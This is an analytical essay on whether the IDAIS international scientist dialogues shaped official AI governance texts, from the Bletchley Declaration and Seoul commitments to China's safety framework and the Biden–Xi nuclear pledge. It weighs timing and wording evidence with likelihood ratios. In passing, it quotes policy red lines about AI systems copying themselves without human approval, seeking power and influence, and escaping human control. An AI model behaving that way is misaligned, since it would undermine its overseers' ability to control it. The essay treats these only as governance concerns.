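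The closest official text came two months later, in May 2024, when 16 companies at a summit in Seoul agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The phrase "red lines" does not appear in the commitments. According to the UK government, ministers from 27 countries agreed the next day to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including the risk of AI helping people build biological and chemical weapons.

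China's main contribution was a framework from the standards committee TC260. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version, released in September 2024, as treating AI beyond human control as an extreme scenario. The second version, released in September 2025, added a principle on preventing loss of control (China Daily, 2025).

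A week later campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its French text, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, calls on governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines by the end of 2026. In July 2026 the chair of a Shanghai conference attended by representatives of more than 100 countries and international organisations issued a statement on AI governance. The version that the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) released calls for action to "secure the bottom line of security" and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it contains no promise by the participants to do either.

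These texts all set limits of some kind, but they give different people the job of setting them and attach different consequences.

| Text | Who sets the limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley statement, October 2023 | Left open | Operators shut down the system and all its copies |
| Beijing statement, March 2024 | Governments, by international agreement | Regulators stop the system; countries with weak rules lose market access |
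| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | Each company, with advice from its government and others | The company adds safeguards or, "in the extreme", abandons the model |
| Global Call, September 2025 | Governments, by international agreement | Enforcement the campaigners leave to governments |
| Shanghai chair's statement, July 2026 | Left open | Warning and emergency response |

A company that sets its own threshold can also move it, which the Beijing scientists hoped to prevent. The "bottom line of security" in the Shanghai statement is a minimum level of safety that governments should maintain, rather than a rule for developers about what an AI system must never do.

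Campaigners have tended to count all of this as support for one idea. The Global Call's organisers wrote that major companies at Seoul acknowledged the need for red lines. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article by supporters of the campaign on the OECD's AI website, puts IDAIS, Seoul, the EU's AI Act and China's framework in one history. It also distinguishes limits on how people use AI from limits on how AI behaves. The EU's ban on social scoring, for example, restricts what people do with AI, whereas the scientists in Beijing were mostly concerned with what AI might do without permission. Someone who ignores this distinction will find many more matches with the scientists' red lines.

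### Three words from Beijing

Almost every general idea in the IDAIS statements had already appeared elsewhere. Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* credits the Shanghai meeting of July 2025 with "the first global call" to keep AI under human control. But the IDAIS scientists had asked for "sufficient human control" at Ditchley Park two years earlier, Zhang Jun had warned the Security Council about runaway AI before that, and Xue Lan's committee had put human control into Chinese ethical norms in 2021. When the phrase appears in the Shanghai statement of 2026, those norms are at least as likely a source as any dialogue.

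The wording test gives one result in the organisers' favour. The Beijing scientists wrote that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Ten weeks later, the ministers at Seoul listed among their concerns "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission".

People who test AI models were already using the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023, so the ministers could have used it without the Beijing statement. The phrase "explicit human approval" is a better sign of copying, though a lawyer might have chosen it independently. If the officer thought the phrase five times as likely with influence as without it, her estimate of the probability of influence would rise from 20 to 56 per cent, which is only slightly better than even. This is the best match between an IDAIS statement and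 an official text on red lines.

Bengio is the obvious person to have carried the phrase from Beijing to Seoul, since he signed the Beijing statement while leading the scientific report that governments had commissioned for the same series of summits. The dialogue deserves credit if the phrase was new in Beijing and he took it to Seoul. But if he or a colleague had already been using it for months, both statements drew on that earlier use. Dated drafts of the ministers' statement, with the name of whoever added the three words, would be strong evidence of which happened.

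A campaign document, the article on the OECD's website, unmistakably copies wording from the Beijing statement. It discusses how to define an AI system that is "unduly increasing its power and influence". The scientists in Beijing had ruled out actions that "unduly increase its power and influence". The Seoul company commitments and the Shanghai statement of 2026 share no comparable phrase with the Beijing statement.

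By September 2024, the dialogue was itself borrowing ideas from companies and officials. The Venice scientists wrote in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) that their early-warning thresholds built on companies' "responsible scaling policies", which tie a developer's safeguards to how capable its models are. They also praised the two government summits held by then. A later match between the Venice statement and a government plan could therefore reflect ideas the government already held rather than the dialogue's influence.

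### Five days after Ditchley Park

The organisers' website dates the Ditchley meeting to 31 October 2023, the day they released the statement. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, gives the dates as 18–20 October. The meeting therefore seems to have taken place longer before Bletchley than the publication date suggests, but the extra time supports the organisers' claim of influence only if officials were still writing the Bletchley declaration.

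British officials had already written most of the summit communiqué when the scientists gathered. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, described a draft dated 16 October, two days before the scientists' meeting began. Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October, five days after the scientists went home, and a person familiar with the draft said that the British were already close to a final version.

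The draft already contained the warning of catastrophic harm, so the warning cannot have come from Ditchley Park. The draft was accompanied by a proposal for an annual "state of the science" report by academics from different countries. This became the report that Bengio chairs, and a historian who knew only that Bengio had been at Ditchley Park could easily have credited the dialogue with the report.

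Comparing the draft with the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) shows what changed in those two weeks.

| Draft of 16 October | Declaration of 1 November |
|---|---|
| Harm from "the most dangerous capabilities" | Harm from "the most significant capabilities" |
| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
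| "potentially dangerous frontier AI capabilities" | AI systems that are "potentially harmful" |
| AI "must be" safe | AI "should be" safe |

All these changes made the text milder, while the scientists were asking for a stronger one. The sentence on AI that seeks influence is especially awkward for the organisers. It resembles the Beijing red line on power-seeking, but British officials wrote it five months before the Beijing meeting, and someone removed it in the fortnight when the Ditchley scientists met.

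Two phrases in the final text resemble the Ditchley Park statement. The scientists wanted AI systems "aligned with their designer's intent", and the governments wrote of "alignment with human intent". The scientists also called for "a global network" of safety research institutions, and the governments resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research". But "alignment" is the standard name for the problem among safety researchers, several of whom were advising the British government, and international declarations often call for networks. A ratio not far above 1.5 is therefore reasonable for each phrase.

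Milligan and Deutsch quoted only parts of the draft, so the sentence on the network may have been there on 16 October. The complete draft would show whether it was. To find out who replaced the warning about influence-seeking AI, a researcher would need the versions that circulated between 16 and 25 October and each country's comments on them. China's comments would be the most interesting, because the scientists' meeting may have reassured Beijing that signing was safe. That would be a real effect, but comparing the wording of the texts could not detect it.

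### Two July conferences in Shanghai

The same problem recurred in 2025. The fourth IDAIS meeting ran in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July, and China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July at the World AI Conference in the same city. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that the plan contained 13 proposals and that the country's premier opened the conference. The Chinese officials who launched the plan are very unlikely to have rewritten it between the end of the IDAIS meeting and the launch the next day.

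Some of the plan matches the scientists' requests anyway. They wanted compulsory safety evaluations and research into safe design, and the plan includes systems for testing AI and more spending on safety research. The conference had been committed to AI safety for at least a year. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) already called for "ensuring safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". Concordia AI's summary of the plan's safety provisions does not include global red lines, the scientists' most distinctive request.

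Venice is a better candidate for influence than Shanghai. The scientists there had asked for contingency plans for AI emergencies and for countries to recognise one another's safety frameworks. Ten months later, enough time for an idea to pass through several ministries, the plan provided for emergency response and "mutually recognized" safety tests. But trade negotiators have sought mutual recognition of product standards for decades, so the match makes influence only slightly more likely. Drafts of the plan from before and after September 2024 would show whether these provisions were added after Venice.

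TC260's framework is another near miss, and a harder case to judge. The committee released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, the day after the Venice meeting ended, so the meeting did not influence it. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) describes itself as implementing China's own Global AI Governance Initiative. The foreign ministry's text of that initiative is dated 20 October 2023, when the scientists were still at Ditchley Park. This stated origin is weak evidence, however, because a Chinese standards committee has good reason to credit its own leaders regardless of what its staff have read.

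Version 2.0 of the framework came out seven weeks after the Shanghai meeting and added a principle on loss of control, which the scientists had just discussed. Wang Yingchun, who explained the change on the website of China's internet regulator, works at Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the meeting's hosts. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) treated the framework as a guide to the views of China's technical experts and policy advisers. If those experts wrote it, they could have included their own fears about AI without meeting foreign scientists.

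Some of them had already been talking to the leadership. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist whose name is not on the first four IDAIS statements, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. At the July conference he warned that self-improving AI could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Nobody outside the April briefing knows whether he said the same there. If he did, the leadership heard the warning three months before the IDAIS scientists met in Shanghai. The deciding evidence is in the committee's own file, particularly whether the new principle was in the draft on 21 July.

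The July 2026 conference took place three months after the London meeting, and its chair's statement matches the scientists' requests more closely. According to Tsinghua IIIS, the London scientists asked governments to protect critical infrastructure and strengthen the safeguards on frontier models against non-state attackers. The chair's statement warns of threats to infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, asks leading companies to equip their models with "necessary guardrails", and names terrorists and criminal gangs.

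The infrastructure clause passes the timing test, and the subject was prominent in London, but it does poorly on the other tests. By April everyone who followed AI knew that models had become good at finding security holes, and governments already know that power stations matter. The London statement's more distinctive demands, such as compulsory screening of DNA orders or thresholds that delay a model's release, would have been better evidence, but the chair's statement includes neither. The organisers' case for this clause would fail if a draft from March 2026 already contained the passage on infrastructure, and would remain possible if it did not.

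### Briefings, a footnote and a visit to Tsinghua

Contact between IDAIS and Chinese officials is well documented, and the organisers are right to treat it as significant. The group briefed Chinese officials in Beijing in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025. Hinton, Andrew Yao and two American technology executives also met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Hinton later met a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI noted that the official accounts of both meetings do not reveal which risks the participants discussed.

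Briefings are more likely if a dialogue has influence, but they are also quite likely if it has none, because officials see famous visitors for many reasons. The officer might judge them twice as likely with influence as without, which would raise her probability of influence from 20 to 33 per cent. She could go higher if an official had asked for a follow-up paper, or if those briefed had been drafting a text at the time, but she can't check because the organisers haven't named the officials. A list of who attended and what each did in the following six months would be more useful evidence than another account of their enthusiasm.

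The dialogues also involved people close to the Seoul commitments. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, as a signatory in Beijing. Two months later, his company was one of the 16 that agreed to the commitments. The discussion in Beijing may have made him more willing to sign, but the other 15 companies signed without having a chief executive at the dialogue, which suggests that he might have signed anyway.

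The ITU report is more formal evidence, since an intergovernmental body published it. It names the Ditchley and Beijing statements and claims that Track II initiatives "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations". The organisers have always said this, and a United Nations agency appears to confirm it.

The footnote to the claim undermines that impression. It cites a 2025 paper on promising topics for US-China dialogues, whose first author is S. Siddiqui. This is very probably the Saad Siddiqui who works on AI policy at the Safe AI Forum and signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. The next footnote, on what the dialogues discussed, cites Oliver Guest's guide for organisers. The ITU seems to have learned about the dialogues' influence from people who help run them.

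Siddiqui may well be right, and he is in a good position to know. But readers who treat the ITU's sentence as independent support for the organisers' claim count the organisers twice, as with Galton's villages. The citation shows that somebody at the ITU had read the statements, or at least a paper about them, but it isn't evidence that any negotiator changed position. The ITU report doesn't identify a negotiation in which one did.

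The Safe AI Forum's visit to Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance on 6 March 2026 is useful because the institute recorded who spoke and about what. According to I-AIIG (2026), attendees included experts from the China AI Safety and Development Association and from CAICT, a research body under a Chinese ministry. The visitors presented their work on rules for frontier AI, the design of international agreements and ways to verify compliance. A Tsinghua professor presented his research on governing human-like AI.

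The institute reported no decision or joint paper. If the visit influenced Chinese policy, verification is the subject to look for in later official texts, because it was on the agenda and is still rare in them. The chair's statement four months later does not mention it. That omission is weak evidence against influence after so short a time, but it would be stronger if the next few Chinese texts also left verification out. The visitors may also have taken ideas home, since they heard what Chinese experts were working on six weeks before the London meeting.

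### What officials left out

Ignored ideas are easier to count than adopted ones, though they get less attention. The Bletchley Declaration contains none of the main measures in the Ditchley statement, such as registration of models or the one-third share of research budgets. Fortune (2023), citing the *Financial Times*, reported at the time that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a statement with stricter measures than the Declaration's, apparently the Ditchley statement.

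The Beijing statement did somewhat better at Seoul. The scientists had asked for investment in "red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and the companies agreed to do this internally and externally. They also agreed to assess their models against thresholds, a weaker version of having to prove that a model will not cross a red line. They did not agree to registration, international audits, conditions on market access or the one-third share. Leading companies had reason to accept the measures that made it into the agreement.

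Suppose a dialogue with real influence would get none of its unusual proposals into an official text 45 per cent of the time, and one without influence 90 per cent of the time. A complete failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and lowers the officer's estimate from 20 to 11 per cent. These figures allow for influence that doesn't show up in official texts. A government may ignore a demand for compulsory shutdown even though the scientists persuaded it to worry about deception.

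After these tests, the organisers can still claim credit for a few words in the Seoul ministers' statement. The Venice dialogue may also have contributed to the 2025 action plan, and the Shanghai dialogue to version 2.0 of the Chinese framework. The broader claim that IDAIS gave governments the idea of limits on dangerous AI largely fails. Experts, companies and at least one ambassador had that idea first, and the governments that adopted it mostly chose the companies' version.

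### Who decides to use nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This single sentence from two governments is a much narrower subject to investigate than red lines. Different dialogues might also claim credit for it. The IDAIS statements from Ditchley Park, Beijing and Venice do not mention the control of nuclear weapons. The scientists who met in Beijing wanted to stop AI from helping people design weapons of mass destruction, which is a separate problem.

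Later descriptions have slightly broadened the sentence. The ITU report says the two countries agreed that only humans will hold "nuclear launch authority". The Global Call's organisers give the example of a ban on delegating launch authority or "critical command-and-control decisions" to AI, and describe this as a principle already agreed. The leaders spoke only of the decision to use the weapons. They promised nothing about AI in the early-warning systems that would inform that decision, though its use there poses some of the danger.

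Jack Shanahan said the agreement was "only possible" because of Track II talks, but he credited years of such dialogue and no single group. One obvious candidate is the series on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution and Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua began in 2019, five years before the agreement. It had the right subject and the right people.

The test of earlier appearance is nearly decisive for the American side. The Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Pentagon's main public statement of nuclear policy, committed the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. American officials would therefore have wanted this sentence in November even without a dialogue. The likelihood ratio for the content is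 about 1, so the officer's estimate stays at 20 per cent.

Any claim that Track II dialogues had influence has to rest on China's decision. In November 2024, China made the pledge that the United States had been seeking. Either something changed between May and November, or Chinese leaders had already accepted the principle and were waiting for a good moment to announce it. Unofficial talks could have helped in either case. Chinese experts may have assured their government that the American request was not a trap, or told the Americans which wording Xi could accept.

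Officials had other ways to learn the same things. The two governments held their own talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and their diplomats prepared the leaders' meeting directly. China also gave up very little by making the pledge if it had no plan to let a machine launch its missiles. Xi may have agreed because the pledge was an easy success for a last meeting with a departing president.

Shanahan's testimony is weak evidence, because a participant who believed in the talks would probably say the same whether or not they had mattered. It deserves a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.5. An account from inside the government, like Sarah Beran's of the military talks, would be stronger evidence. If an official with her access said that a Chinese expert had signalled acceptance of the nuclear sentence in an unofficial meeting before any Chinese diplomat did, a ratio of 10 would be reasonable, and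 the estimate would rise to 71 per cent.

The wording test is useless here, because there are few ways to write that humans should control nuclear weapons. A researcher would instead want the minutes of the Track II meetings between May and November 2024, the American preparatory papers for the leaders' meeting, and interviews with the Chinese diplomats who approved the sentence. The minutes are the easiest to get, since private institutions hold them and could publish them at any time. They would also show what else the experts proposed on military AI, and how much of it the two leaders left out.
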